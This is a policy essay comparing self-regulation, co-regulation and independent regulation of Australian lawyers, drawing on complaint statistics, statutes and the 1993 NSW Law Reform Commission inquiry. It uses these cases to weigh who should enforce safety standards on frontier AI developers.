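# Self-regulation, co-regulation or an independent regulator: what Australian lawyer discipline suggests about enforcing frontier AI safety standards

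## What do self-regulation, co-regulation and independent regulation mean?

Self-regulation, co-regulation and independent regulation are three ways of dividing the work of making and enforcing rules between an industry or occupation and the state. Australian states and territories have divided this work differently for lawyers. In some, professional societies have disciplined their own members, while in others an outside official does much of the work. Several governments changed the division after inquiries or scandals. Governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies could make and enforce their own rules, share the task with a public body, or answer to a regulator they do not control.

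Under self-regulation, an association of the regulated people or firms sets the rules and investigates and disciplines its members, with or without statutory power. Under co-regulation, a statute divides these tasks between such an association and a public body that can supervise or override it. Under independent regulation, a public body that the regulated people or firms do not control receives, investigates and decides cases.

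Official and academic sources use these terms in somewhat different ways. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, defines self-regulation as a voluntary scheme with no legal backstop, and its *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015) describes the pure form as rare. By that definition, a law society that disciplines solicitors under powers granted by parliament is not self-regulating. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC, 2012) used "co-regulation" for arrangements that industry develops and runs and that legislation makes enforceable. *Structural Types of Professional Regulation* (Chellew and Roberts, 2016) applies the word to any statute that gives a professional association part of the rule-making or administration, and notes that real regimes rarely fit a single type. One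 reason is that associations were once the main regulators of professions, and governments added direct regulation first and mixed forms later, a history recounted in *Regulatory structures* (Chellew and Kingsford Smith).

### Why the labels mislead

In April 2025, Jennifer Ball, then President of the Law Society of New South Wales, the association of that state's solicitors, addressed the Commonwealth Law Conference. She described a system that became "co-regulatory" in 1994, when the state created a Legal Services Commissioner to receive complaints about lawyers. Yet the title, *Independent self-regulation of solicitors in New South Wales* (Ball, 2025), suggests that solicitors are in sole charge.

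Ball's usage is internally consistent. Ball treats co-regulation as one of several ways to achieve self-regulation, and "independent" in the title means independent of government. In the definition of independent regulation given above, it means independent of the regulated. These two kinds of independence can conflict, because a larger role for the Law Society makes lawyers more independent of the government but makes their regulator less independent of them.

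One statute uses both senses of "independent". The Legal Profession Uniform Law governs lawyers in New South Wales and Victoria, which adopted it in July 2015, and in Western Australia, which adopted it in July 2022, according to the Law Society of WA's *The Legislation*. Western Australia's *Legal Profession Uniform Law (WA)* lists among its objectives a "co-regulatory framework" that preserves an appropriate level of independence from the executive government. A later provision requires the authority in charge of discipline to be "an independent entity" and allows it to delegate disciplinary functions to a professional association. Here "independent" most naturally means independent of the profession, since an association that could hold the power itself would not need it delegated.

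Advertising shows a different mismatch between label and practice. The industry writes the codes and runs the system at no cost to government, and Ad Standards' *What is self-regulation?* calls this self-regulation. However, a panel independent of the industry decides every complaint. The ALRC thought "quasi-regulation", meaning government influence without formal rules, might describe the system equally well, because governments might have legislated if the industry had not acted.

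### The functions behind the labels

Industry codes exist under most forms of regulation, as ACMA points out, and the forms differ most in how they secure compliance. Knowing who wrote the rules is therefore little help in telling them apart. It is more useful to ask who performs each function of regulation.

| Function | For lawyers | A possible counterpart for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Writing rules on conduct and clients' money | Writing rules on testing, security and reporting |
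| Licensing | Granting, renewing or refusing permission to practise | Granting or refusing permission to train or release a model |
| Monitoring | Checking accounts and auditing practices | Inspecting test results and security measures |
| Receiving complaints | Taking grievances from clients and others | Taking reports from users, staff and researchers |
| Investigating | Demanding documents and explanations | Demanding records and access to models |
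| Prosecuting | Bringing a case before a tribunal | Bringing a case before a court or tribunal |
| Adjudicating | Deciding whether a breach occurred and what follows | Deciding whether a breach occurred and what follows |
| Funding | Paying for the system through fees, other income or taxes | Paying for the system through levies or taxes |
| Appointing the decision-makers | Choosing commissioners, committees and tribunal members | Choosing the regulator's head, board and expert panels |

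The last two functions are easy to overlook. A body can hold every formal power over an industry and still rely on that industry to fund it or nominate its members.

### The terms of lawyer discipline

Most Australian lawyers in private practice work as solicitors or barristers. Solicitors deal directly with clients, prepare documents and often hold clients' money, while barristers mainly argue cases in court and give specialist advice. Law societies represent solicitors, and bar associations represent barristers. The Law Society of New South Wales represents the state's solicitors, who number more than 45,000 according to *Inside the agenda of the new NSW Law Society president* (Robbie, 2026).

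A Supreme Court admits a person to the profession, but a lawyer also needs a practising certificate, a renewable licence to work. New South Wales' *Legal Profession Uniform Law Application Legislation Amendment Act 2015* gave the power to grant these certificates to the governing councils of the two associations: the Law Society Council for solicitors and the Bar Council for barristers. It also gave the Law Society Council most of the supervision of trust accounts.

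A trust account is a bank account in which a law practice keeps its clients' money, such as the price of a house before settlement. Under Western Australia's text of the Uniform Law, the practice must hold that money exclusively for the client and pay it out only as the client directs. An outside examiner must check the records once a year, and anyone who causes a shortfall without reasonable excuse risks up to five years in prison. If a client still loses money, typically because a lawyer stole it, the client can claim on a fidelity fund. Solicitors in private practice, but not barristers, pay into this fund each year.

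The Uniform Law has two grades of wrongdoing. The lower, unsatisfactory professional conduct, includes work that falls below the competence and diligence the public is entitled to expect of a reasonably competent lawyer. The higher, professional misconduct, includes a substantial or consistent failure to meet a reasonable standard. It also includes behaviour, even outside legal work, that would show the lawyer is not a fit and proper person to practise. A carelessly missed deadline might fall into the lower grade, and theft from a trust account would ordinarily fall into the higher.

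The grade determines who may decide the case. A regulator can itself make a finding of unsatisfactory professional conduct and then caution or reprimand the lawyer, order a reduction in fees, or impose a fine of up to A$25,000. Only a tribunal can make a finding of professional misconduct. It can fine the lawyer up to A$100,000, suspend or cancel the practising certificate, and recommend that the Supreme Court remove the lawyer's name from its roll.

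In New South Wales, statute gives responsibility for complaints about lawyers to the Legal Services Commissioner, an officer outside the profession. The Commissioner may delegate any disciplinary function to either council, direct how the council uses it, and take a case back and decide it afresh. The associations use these delegated powers. The NSW Bar Association's *Instrument of Delegation* (2025) assigns a range of functions, including the Commissioner's, to particular staff positions. The statute would allow a Commissioner to delegate almost every case or almost none, and "co-regulation" would accurately describe both arrangements.

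Rule-making follows a different process. The Law Council of Australia, the national body for the profession, may draft the conduct rules for solicitors, and the Australian Bar Association may draft those for barristers. The Legal Services Council, a statutory body, must approve the drafts. A committee of attorneys-general then has 30 days to veto them, but only on limited grounds, such as that a rule would restrict competition against the public interest. So within one "co-regulatory" state, professional associations draft the rules and license their own members, a public officer delegates disciplinary power to them, and a tribunal decides the most serious cases.

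### Frontier AI developers and safety standards

A safety standard for frontier AI sets requirements for how a developer secures its models and assesses, limits and reports their dangers. Those dangers include models helping with biological or computer attacks, or acting in ways their operators cannot control. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model and the computers that run it with adequate cybersecurity.

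Much of such a standard depends on judgement. Someone has to decide whether testing was thorough enough and security was "adequate", just as someone has to decide what the public may expect of a reasonably competent lawyer. In both fields the adjudicator gives the words much of their practical meaning, so a developer that judged its own compliance would largely be setting its own standard, even if a legislature had written the text.

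### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to decide on one basis also has an interest that could sway the decision. The conflict comes from the decision-maker's position, so it exists even if every decision is fair. Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the interests of those it regulates. It can develop slowly, as officials come to rely on an industry for information, staff or future jobs, and it can affect even a public body that began with no conflict of interest.

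Australian lawyers' associations openly combine the two roles that raise this concern, representing lawyers and regulating them. The Law Society of NSW's *What we do* lists representing solicitors' interests alongside licensing them and enforcing professional standards. In a January 2026 message from the society, its incoming President included both advocacy for members and co-regulation of the profession in a list of its services. The NSW Bar Association's *President's Message* (2025) places the "interests and standards" of practising barristers at the heart of that association's objects. This is not evidence of biased decisions, but it does mean that one organisation may have to defend lawyers as a group while disciplining individual lawyers. Chellew and Roberts raised the same difficulty about British financial planners, whose associations both represent them and certify their standing,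 but left it as a question for research.

The Uniform Law treats the problem as more serious for fidelity funds than for discipline. Whoever runs a fidelity fund must have claims decided "at arm's length from the legal profession" and must publish a statement each year on how it does so. The safeguard for discipline is weaker, since an independent authority holds the power but may pass cases to the association. This could allow capture, because a commissioner who relied on an association for most investigations might seldom have the knowledge or staff to overrule it, even with the legal power to do so.

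### Why compare lawyers with AI developers?

Legal practice and frontier AI development both depend on expertise that outsiders lack. The Australian Council of Professions includes "special knowledge" in its definition of a profession. A Law Society President quoted that definition in LSJ's *Welcome to Ethics and Standards Quarterly* when explaining why a membership organisation should help to discipline lawyers. Ball asked whether government-appointed regulators can fully understand the nuances of legal practice. That doubt is at least as strong for AI, where a developer may be the only party that knows how it trained a model and what its internal tests found. Lawyers and AI developers have also both asked to police themselves. Lawyers' associations have defended their role in discipline for decades, and frontier developers have offered voluntary commitments and their own safety policies,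 sometimes as an alternative to binding rules.

Under official Australian guidance, the choice of a form of regulation depends on risk and public interest as well as expertise. The same ALRC (2012) report lists the use of industry knowledge among the claimed advantages of self-regulation and co-regulation. It also sets out the federal government's criteria, which favour direct regulation where a problem is high-risk or has a high impact, and self-regulation where the risk is low and no strong public interest is at stake. For frontier AI these considerations conflict, because the companies that know most about the models are also the source of a potentially severe risk. The conflict would ease somewhat if developers supplied technical evidence or helped to draft standards but did not decide whether they had broken them.

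The comparison is an analogy, not an established research finding. A result about lawyers supports an argument about AI only if the feature that produced it is present in both fields, and lawyers and AI developers differ in ways that affect their incentives. Australia is useful because its jurisdictions enforce very similar standards through different bodies. Queensland, for instance, has stayed outside the Uniform Law, but the statutory definition reproduced in its Legal Services Commission's *Unsatisfactory professional conduct* matches the Uniform Law's almost word for word. Differences in how states handle complaints are therefore unlikely to come from what counts as an offence, although they may come from the size of the profession, the money available or the people in charge.

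## Who disciplines lawyers in each Australian state and territory?

Each of Australia's eight states and territories regulates its own lawyers, and no two divide the work in quite the same way. In the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) and the Northern Territory, clients complain about solicitors to the law society, which investigates and decides whether to prosecute. In the six states, complaints go to a public officer or a statutory board. New South Wales then refers much of the disciplinary work back to the profession, while the other states refer back little or none. All eight leave the most serious cases to a tribunal or court outside the professional associations.

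The table shows the position in late 2026. Its last column covers the bodies that handle complaints, not the tribunals. "Practising fees" are what lawyers pay for their practising certificates.

| Jurisdiction | Receives complaints | Investigates | Decides whether to prosecute | Adjudicates serious cases | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Legal Services Commissioner | Commissioner or, on referral, the Law Society Council or Bar Council | Whichever of them has the case | NSW Civil and Administrative Tribunal | Mainly interest on trust accounts |
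| Victoria | Victorian Legal Services Commissioner | Commissioner | Commissioner | Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal | Trust account interest and practising fees |
| Queensland | Legal Services Commissioner | Commissioner; the Bar Association in some cases about barristers | Commissioner | Queensland Civil and Administrative Tribunal (a 2026 bill substitutes the Supreme Court) | Mainly trust account interest |
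| Western Australia | Legal Services and Complaints Committee | Committee | Committee | State Administrative Tribunal | Mainly practising fees |
| South Australia | Legal Profession Conduct Commissioner | Commissioner | Chiefly the Commissioner | Legal Practitioners Disciplinary Tribunal | The fidelity fund |
| Tasmania | Legal Profession Board | Board | Board | Disciplinary Tribunal or Supreme Court | Mainly trust account interest |
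| ACT | Law Society, or the Bar Association for barristers | The same association | The same association | ACT Civil and Administrative Tribunal | Practising fees, among other sources |
| Northern Territory | Law Society | Law Society | Law Society, though a dissatisfied complainant can go to the tribunal | Legal Practitioners Disciplinary Tribunal | Practising fees, among other sources |

### New South Wales: the commissioner can refer a case to the profession

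The Legal Services Commissioner receives every complaint about a New South Wales lawyer, according to the Office of the NSW Legal Services Commissioner's *About Us*. The office tries to resolve consumer matters, such as disputes over poor service. Other complaints are disciplinary matters, which allege unsatisfactory professional conduct or professional misconduct. The Commissioner can keep these or refer them to the lawyer's professional association.

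The Commissioner refers a larger share of complaints about barristers than about solicitors to their professional bodies. The Law Society of NSW's *Legal Regulation Department Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 3,275 written complaints about solicitors in the year to June 2025. The Commissioner referred a record 844 complaints to the society that year, roughly a quarter of the total. But the society receives mostly disciplinary matters, so it probably handles a much larger share of the cases that could end in a penalty. The NSW Bar Association (2022) reported that the Commissioner sent it most complaints about barristers and that it divided them among four professional conduct committees.

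In New South Wales, the body that receives a referred complaint decides it as well as investigating it. The Office of the NSW Legal Services Commissioner's *Instrument of Delegation and Direction* (2024) delegates almost all of the Commissioner's functions over complaints to the Law Society Council. With two small exceptions, the Council may use them only in cases the Commissioner refers to it. The Commissioner can still review decisions internally, take cases back and make further delegations. The Bar Council holds a delegation of the same date, and the NSW Bar Association was still relying on it in December 2025.

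After a referral, the society's legal regulation staff make a preliminary assessment and may recommend closing the complaint or investigating it. The society's Professional Conduct Committee then decides most outcomes. It closed 417 of the 614 matters that ended in 2024–25 and made 10 findings of unsatisfactory professional conduct. Another 9 matters went to the NSW Civil and Administrative Tribunal, where the society's own staff run its cases. In June 2025 the committee had about 40 members, and its chair was also the society's Junior Vice President, an elected leader of the body that represents solicitors.

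The Law Society of NSW can also start cases. Its complaints often begin with its trust account team, which may discover that a solicitor has mishandled clients' money. The society must lodge such a complaint with the Commissioner, who may refer it straight back. The same association could therefore detect a problem, complain about it, investigate it and make the finding. It can also suspend or cancel a solicitor's practising certificate on fitness grounds, which is a licensing decision, not a disciplinary one.

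The Commissioner's reserved powers are the main check on these arrangements, and using them takes staff. The organisation chart in the Office of the NSW Legal Services Commissioner's *Annual Report 2023–2024* shows several vacant posts, including Assistant Commissioner (Legal). The chart covers a single point in time and does not show whether supervision suffered, but the vacancies suggest why an office with few staff might value an association that will take several hundred cases a year.

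### Queensland: the commissioner decides every prosecution

In Queensland, only the Legal Services Commission may receive complaints about lawyers, and only the Commissioner may prosecute lawyers over their professional conduct. The Commissioner may send a complaint to the Queensland Law Society or the Bar Association of Queensland for investigation, but that body must report back, and the Commissioner reviews its findings before deciding what to do.

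Since 1 September 2015, under an agreement with the Queensland Law Society, the Commission has investigated all the complaints it would once have referred to the society, so the society, which represents solicitors, no longer investigates them. The agreement does not cover barristers, and the Commissioner can still refer complaints about them to the Bar Association.

This change came about by agreement. The Queensland Legal Services Commission still lists the Law Society among the bodies to which it may refer a complaint, so a later Commissioner and the society could probably agree to restore the old practice without going to parliament. Likewise, a government that wants an independent regulator to take over investigations may not need a new statute if the existing one already gives the regulator that power and the regulator has the money to use it.

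The Commission nevertheless describes Queensland's system as a "co-regulatory model". The description fits because the two associations still issue practising certificates and set the profession's rules, and the Law Society audits trust accounts. Certificates matter most for discipline. Although the associations have given up most of their role in handling complaints, they can still stop a lawyer from practising by refusing to renew a certificate, or by suspending or cancelling one, subject to appeal.

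This suggests that the discipline of AI companies would depend on who grants permissions as well as who holds formal disciplinary powers. If a developers' association granted permission to release models, it could discipline a company by withholding permission, or protect one by renewing it, even if a public body ran every prosecution.

Queensland is also changing who hears cases against lawyers. The Legal Practice Committee hears less serious cases and the Queensland Civil and Administrative Tribunal hears the rest. In January 2025 the state's Attorney-General commissioned David Thomas to review the tribunal and asked for an early report on lawyers. Thomas delivered 23 recommendations in October, and the Queensland Parliament's *Legal Profession (Strengthening Disciplinary Matters) Amendment Bill 2026 Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a bill to implement them all. The bill moves the tribunal's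 lawyer cases to a single Supreme Court judge, from a date the government will proclaim. It keeps the Legal Practice Committee for claims of unsatisfactory professional conduct.

Under the bill, a lawyer and a layperson would continue to assist in deciding disciplinary proceedings. The explanatory notes justify this on the ground that the views of both the profession and the community should be represented. Queensland has therefore kept lawyers' expertise in adjudication, but the lawyer is one of two advisers to a judge, who makes the decision. Appeals against the associations' licensing decisions would go to the Supreme Court, which would hear the matter afresh and could take new evidence.

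### The two territories: the law society keeps most functions

The ACT and the Northern Territory come closest to self-regulation. In each, a 2006 act gives the law society its disciplinary role. The ACT's *Legal Profession Act 2006* was still in force in May 2026, with recent amendments.

Complaints about ACT solicitors go to the Law Society. The society decides whether to dismiss each complaint, offer mediation or investigate, and it sends the solicitor a copy for a response. If it investigates, it appoints a suitably qualified person to gather evidence and report. The society's Council then dismisses the complaint if there is no reasonable likelihood that the ACT Civil and Administrative Tribunal would find the solicitor guilty of unsatisfactory professional conduct or professional misconduct. Otherwise, the Council may impose a sanction itself, such as a reprimand, a fine or a compensation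 order, or apply to the tribunal, which can suspend the solicitor or remove the solicitor's name from the roll.

Under the test, the Council must predict what an independent tribunal would do. This sensibly spares solicitors from weak prosecutions. The ACT Law Society's *Making a complaint* warns that a client's unsupported word against a solicitor's will not generally be enough. But the tribunal does not see the cases the Council drops because it predicts an acquittal. An independent adjudicator can therefore correct an association's mistake in bringing a prosecution, but not its mistake in failing to bring one. The same would be true of an AI tribunal that heard only the cases an industry body chose to bring.

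Lawyers also make the earlier decisions. The ACT Law Society's *Regulatory committees* (2025) describes a Professional Standards Committee of volunteer practitioners that meets every fortnight to assess and investigate complaints. In August 2025 the society added an interim Conduct Committee, whose members are also volunteer practitioners, to decide disciplinary matters under authority from the Council. The Council approved a Licensing Committee for practising certificates the same month. These committees separate investigation from decision more clearly than before, but the separation is internal because the same Council delegates the work to all of them.

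The ACT society has authority only over solicitors, and barristers answer to their own association. In the Northern Territory, the Law Society deals with complaints about both solicitors and barristers. The Law Society NT's *Make a Complaint* describes the society as the first tier of a three-tier system, below the Legal Practitioners Disciplinary Tribunal and the Supreme Court. The society investigates complaints, refers serious ones to the tribunal and can deal with others itself. It can issue a reprimand only if it concludes that the tribunal would be reasonably likely to find the lawyer guilty, and it keeps a public list of the reprimands it has issued.

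In the Northern Territory, a complainant who is unhappy with how the Law Society handled a case can take it to the Legal Practitioners' Disciplinary Tribunal. This partly fills the gap left when the society decides not to prosecute. In *Calabro v Maley and Law Society NT* (2026), a complainant without a lawyer appealed, with the Law Society and the practitioner, who was represented by a King's Counsel, as respondents. The tribunal heard the appeal in August 2025 and gave its decision in February 2026. An outside body can therefore review the society's handling of a complaint, but only if the complainant is persistent enough to pursue it.

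### Victoria, South Australia, Western Australia and Tasmania

Victoria is at the opposite end of the scale from the territories. Two linked public authorities, the Victorian Legal Services Board and the Victorian Legal Services Commissioner, regulate its lawyers, and the Commissioner handles complaints. The statute Victoria shares with New South Wales allows the Commissioner to delegate this work to an association, but according to the regulator's current published list, the Commissioner delegates powers only to the regulator's own staff. The Board does delegate some functions to the Law Institute of Victoria, which represents solicitors, and to the Victorian Bar, but it also has its own licensing managers and advisers, whereas in New South Wales and Queensland the associations do the licensing.

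South Australia resembles Queensland. An outside officer, the Legal Profession Conduct Commissioner (2025), handles complaints and regulates the conduct of all barristers and solicitors in the state, as well as interstate and registered foreign lawyers who practise there. The Law Society of South Australia still helps administer practising certificates.

Western Australia and Tasmania are harder to classify because they use boards and committees. In Western Australia, the Legal Services and Complaints Committee works alongside the Legal Practice Board, which issues practising certificates and consists mostly of lawyers. In Tasmania, the Legal Profession Board receives and investigates complaints, and the Law Society of Tasmania issues certificates. The Board was created under the *Legal Profession Act 2007* and has both lawyers and lay members. Neither state leaves complaints to the lawyers'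 professional association, but both give individual lawyers a large say in what happens to those complaints.

Unlike a law society president, a board member has no duty to lobby for the profession, which removes one conflict of interest. But the member may still share the profession's assumptions, know the people who come before the board, or want to avoid setting a standard that would be awkward for their own practice. Whether such a board counts as an independent regulator depends on whether lawyers control it, and therefore on who appoints the members and how many are lawyers.

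Ranked roughly from most to least control by the profession over complaints about solicitors, the jurisdictions are the two territories, New South Wales, the two states with boards, and then Queensland, South Australia and Victoria. If licensing is also counted, Queensland and South Australia move back towards the middle, and Western Australia moves further from control by the associations because a statutory board issues its practising certificates.

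### Who pays for discipline?

In most states, the largest source of money for regulating lawyers is the interest on clients' money in law practices' trust accounts, rather than taxes or lawyers' own income. A trust account may hold many clients' money at once, often for only a few days. Working out each client's share of the interest would cost more than the share was worth, so state law directs the interest into a statutory fund. These funds also support legal aid and other public purposes.

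In New South Wales, the Public Purpose Fund helps fund both the Commissioner's office and the Law Society of NSW's regulatory work within the co-regulatory system. The society reports each year how much of that work was paid for by this fund and the Fidelity Fund. It therefore does not have to cover the whole cost of discipline from membership fees. If it did, members might have a reason to resist expensive investigations. Victoria also has a Public Purpose Fund. Queensland and Tasmania also rely on trust account interest, and in South Australia the interest passes through the fidelity fund, along with part of lawyers' fees.

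Western Australia relies more heavily on practising fees, and the two territory law societies also collect them. Lawyers pay these fees to the bodies that regulate them, but because every lawyer must pay to keep working, no individual lawyer has much leverage. The risk of undue influence is greater where a few large payers supply most of the budget and could threaten to withhold it or lobby to reduce it.

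Trust account interest rises and falls with interest rates and the amount of money passing through lawyers' accounts, so a regulator's income can shrink for reasons unconnected with the number of complaints. But it does give legal regulators a source of money other than the profession and the treasury. Frontier AI developers hold no comparable pool of other people's money, so an AI regulator would have to depend on taxes or charges to the industry. With only a handful of frontier developers, each would pay a large share of any levy.

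### The Uniform Law and the states that stayed out

Victoria, New South Wales and Western Australia share a statute, the Uniform Law, but discipline lawyers differently. The Uniform Law is a schedule to a Victorian act, and New South Wales and Western Australia have applied it as their own law. Each state chooses the local authority that carries it out. New South Wales chose a Commissioner who shares cases with the lawyers' professional associations, Victoria chose a Commissioner who does not, and Western Australia chose a committee.

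The Legal Services Council sits above these local bodies and approves the profession's rules. The Law Council of Australia and the Australian Bar Association each nominate one of its members. A Commissioner for Uniform Legal Services Regulation works with the Council to promote consistent practice among the states. The Commissioner does not hear appeals in individual cases, but can issue guidelines and study results, as in a 2024 project on remedies for clients in which the Law Society of NSW took part. The Commissioner cannot take a complaint away from a local regulator on the ground that the regulator seems too close to the profession.

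The original plan was more ambitious. In 2009 the Council of Australian Governments, then the forum of federal, state and territory leaders, commissioned a single national law for the profession. A taskforce's 2010 draft included a national board to make rules and a national ombudsman to oversee complaints. The federal government could not impose the scheme on its own because the states are mainly responsible for regulating lawyers, so each parliament had to choose whether to join.

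Most states and territories chose not to join the national scheme. New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland and the Northern Territory agreed to proceed in 2011, but Queensland and the Northern Territory later withdrew. Cost was one obstacle, because smaller jurisdictions would have to help pay for a national layer of regulation even though many of their lawyers seldom worked across a border and would gain little from common rules. Governments were also reluctant to give up authority over their local professions, and judges and lawyers' associations objected that early versions of the scheme gave attorneys-general too much influence over the national board. New South Wales and Victoria went ahead in 2015, under the more modest name of "uniform" law. After Western Australia joined in 2022, the scheme covered about three-quarters of Australian lawyers.

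The national reformers also wanted someone other than the profession to decide claims on fidelity funds. In some places the solicitors' association decided which claims to pay, and each successful claim reduced a fund that the association's members might have to replenish. This conflict of interest is more direct than the one in discipline, where leniency towards a colleague saves members no money.

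That proposal became the Uniform Law's arm's-length requirement. Under its wording, an association could still manage the fund if someone sufficiently removed from the association decided the claims. Queensland, which is outside the scheme, lets its Law Society decide claims and relies on a right of appeal. Under the 2026 bill described by the Queensland Parliament, a client whose claim the society refused could ask the Supreme Court to consider it afresh. The Uniform Law is meant to remove the conflict of interest before the first decision, whereas Queensland's method works only if a client who has already lost money is willing to go to court.

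## What was the record when law societies disciplined their own members?

Law societies generally took theft and other grave misconduct seriously, but they investigated everyday complaints poorly and dismissed most of them. The evidence comes mainly from two states. In New South Wales, an official inquiry read a sample of complaint files in 1992. In Queensland, newspaper reports about one law firm led to two inquiries in 2002, and researchers later analysed the recorded disciplinary cases against solicitors since 1930. The New South Wales files include complaints that the lawyers' associations dropped, but the Queensland cases include only those that reached a hearing.

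### The New South Wales system before 1994

Under the Legal Profession Act 1987, the Law Society Council received and investigated complaints about solicitors in New South Wales, and the Bar Council did the same for barristers. Each council could dismiss a complaint, reprimand the lawyer or refer the case for a hearing. A Standards Board heard charges of unsatisfactory professional conduct, and a Disciplinary Tribunal heard the more serious charges of professional misconduct. If a council dismissed a complaint, the complainant could ask a Conduct Review Panel, made up mostly of non-lawyers, to review the decision.

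The associations called this "co-regulation", but they had effective control. They nominated the lawyers on the board, the tribunal and the panel, and chose which cases went to a hearing.

The NSW Law Reform Commission's *Scrutiny of the Legal Profession* (1993) grew out of a 1991 agreement between the state's Premier and three independent members of parliament that lawyers should be accountable to someone outside the profession. The government asked the Commission, a public body that advises on changes to the law, to inquire. The Commission objected that its instructions assumed a new system was necessary, and the government reworded them to ask whether one was.

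In late 1992 a team from the Commission spent two days at the Law Society reading every fourth complaint file from the first half of 1991, 144 in all. It spent another day on 37 of the 80 complaints made about barristers that year. The team recorded how the associations had handled each complaint but did not reinvestigate any, so the files can show that an investigation was weak, but not how many dismissed complaints deserved to succeed.

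### What the solicitors' files showed

The Law Society investigated mainly by post. Its staff sent the complaint to the solicitor and the solicitor's reply to the complainant, then passed further letters between them. They met the complainant in only 7 of the 115 cases for which this information was available. They rarely checked the solicitor's own files, interviewed witnesses or asked a specialist what competent work would have looked like. When the two sides' accounts conflicted, the society preferred the complainant's in just one case. In effect, complainants had to prove their allegations, although the society didn't tell them this in its forms or letters.

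The work was also slow. Well over a third of the complaints took more than six months, and some files contained unexplained gaps of many months.

Few of the 144 complaints led to any penalty. The society dismissed 90 after an investigation, one of them with a reprimand, and another 7 because they were frivolous or lacked detail. It sent 6, about 4%, to a hearing. Another 33 ended because the complainant withdrew or "consented" to closing the file. Typically the solicitor had finally done what the client wanted, such as handing over documents or itemising a bill. The society then wrote to the complainant, saying it would close the file unless they objected within ten days. In these cases there was no sign that anyone had considered whether the solicitor's conduct called for discipline.

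The team found at least one earlier complaint against 81 of the 88 solicitors whose history it could establish. One solicitor was facing 222 complaints. The society did not appear to consider this history when deciding whom to believe. The law also let it dismiss a complaint despite finding unsatisfactory conduct if the solicitor was generally competent and had no other "material" complaints. The society used this provision for solicitors with earlier complaints, apparently because it had dismissed those too. A weak investigation that ended in dismissal could therefore also make the solicitor's next complaint look like a first offence.

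The society also tended to treat each complaint as a private dispute. In one case a solicitor calculated a bill by an improper method, then cut it by about half after independent assessors examined it. The society dismissed the complaint without asking whether the same method had inflated other clients' bills. A similar habit could do more harm in AI regulation, because every user of a model may be exposed to the same fault. If a regulator closed a report once the developer had satisfied the person who made it, the fault could remain for everyone else.

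The society's double role showed most clearly in its letters. Its first letter to a solicitor often offered any help needed in responding and the names of senior solicitors who could advise. It made no such offer to complainants, although the law required it to assist them.

The NSW Law Reform Commission mainly criticised how the society handled complaints about delay, rudeness and poor work, which clients cared about but lawyers did not regard as disciplinary matters. It thought that serious allegations usually received enough attention, if rather slowly. It did not doubt the sincerity of the people involved, and it did not conclude that the society set out to protect solicitors. The state's Chief Magistrate, Ian Pike, was more critical. He told the inquiry that magistrates had themselves complained about lawyers, with unsatisfactory results, and that the associations responded effectively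 only when money was missing.

### Why barristers' complaints fared better

The Bar Association had the same conflict of interest as the Law Society but investigated much more thoroughly. A practising barrister led each investigation, often obtaining transcripts and diaries, questioning judges and opposing lawyers, and sometimes consulting an expert. The investigator then wrote a reasoned report, and the complainant normally received a copy. In two cases the original complaint failed, but the Bar Council acted on something else that emerged during the investigation. One of those barristers lost the right to practise for six months. Of the 37 complaints, 7 went to a hearing and 3 ended in a reprimand. The NSW Law Reform Commission detected no inherent bias in favour of barristers.

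Part of the difference came from the complaints. Lawyers or their associations made 15 of the 37, so many were already framed in legal terms. Lawyers' complaints were often about matters between lawyers, such as advertising or dealing with a client without a solicitor, and were more likely to end in a penalty than clients' complaints about poor service. The Bar Association also received only about a twentieth as many complaints as the Law Society, but it was still slow because its volunteers had to fit investigations around their own trials. Half of the complaints with a known closing date took longer than six months.

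A conflict of interest therefore cannot by itself explain the Law Society's poor investigations. Its caseload and methods also mattered, and an outside body that handled thousands of complaints by exchanging letters might do little better. The cost to members does not explain much either, because both associations recovered all their disciplinary expenses from interest on clients' money.

### The abandoned survey and the opinion poll

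The NSW Law Reform Commission also wanted to ask people who had been through the system what they thought of it. Only the Law Society had the names and addresses of people who had complained about solicitors. In June 1992 the society refused to help, citing confidentiality, although it readily let the Commission read its files. The Commission then proposed anonymous forms that the society itself could post and collect.

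Over the following months the Law Society Council set conditions. It wanted a particular consultant, a matching survey of solicitors, payment for its clerical work and a pilot study. It also asked for a "control group" of people involved in complaints about health professionals. The Commission hired the consultant, John Schwartzkoff, who advised that the pilot was unnecessary and that the control group would reveal little. The council accepted the positive statements in the draft questionnaire but objected to every negative one, such as the statement that involving the society had been a waste of time. The Commission abandoned the survey in October. The Bar Association had been willing to take part, but it received too few complaints to justify a separate survey.

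The society had one reasonable concern. It dismissed most complaints, so most respondents would have been unsuccessful complainants, whose disappointment would not have proved that it treated them unfairly. But the questionnaire also covered courtesy and promptness, and their answers on those could still have been useful. An AI industry body that held the only records of complaints about its members could obstruct an inquiry in the same way, unless the law gave outsiders access to those records.

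The Commission failed to survey complainants, so it paid for a poll of 648 adults in New South Wales. Only about a third knew that the Law Society and Bar Association dealt with complaints about lawyers. Just 16% thought they should, while nearly 80% preferred an independent public authority, most often a commission or ombudsman. But when asked who should sit on a new body, only 10% chose non-lawyers alone, while 46% chose equal numbers of lawyers and non-lawyers.

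The poll measured attitudes, not performance, and its wording may have influenced the result. Before asking who should handle complaints, the interviewers explained that the two associations also represent lawyers. This was accurate and relevant, but it drew attention to the main argument against letting the associations handle complaints.

### The associations' defence and the reform of 1994

Both associations wanted to keep the existing system but improve it. The Law Society argued that an independent legal profession was a constitutional safeguard and that regulating lawyers' conduct was part of that independence. It added that discipline was closely connected to its other functions, that non-lawyers already took part, and that the inquiry was relying on speculation about public perceptions. The Bar Association argued that an outside body would cost more, be less accountable, and encourage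 lawyers to feel less responsible for their own standards.

Most of these submissions came before the file survey, whose findings countered the claim that the case rested only on perceptions. The Commission partly accepted the Bar Association's argument about responsibility, which the findings did not counter.

The NSW Law Reform Commission had put forward three options. The first would keep the councils in charge but separate their regulatory work from their services to members, set time limits and strengthen outside review. The second would transfer all the councils' work on complaints to a new complaints commission. The third would create an ombudsman to receive and investigate complaints but leave the councils to decide whether to dismiss them, reprimand the lawyer or refer the case for a hearing.

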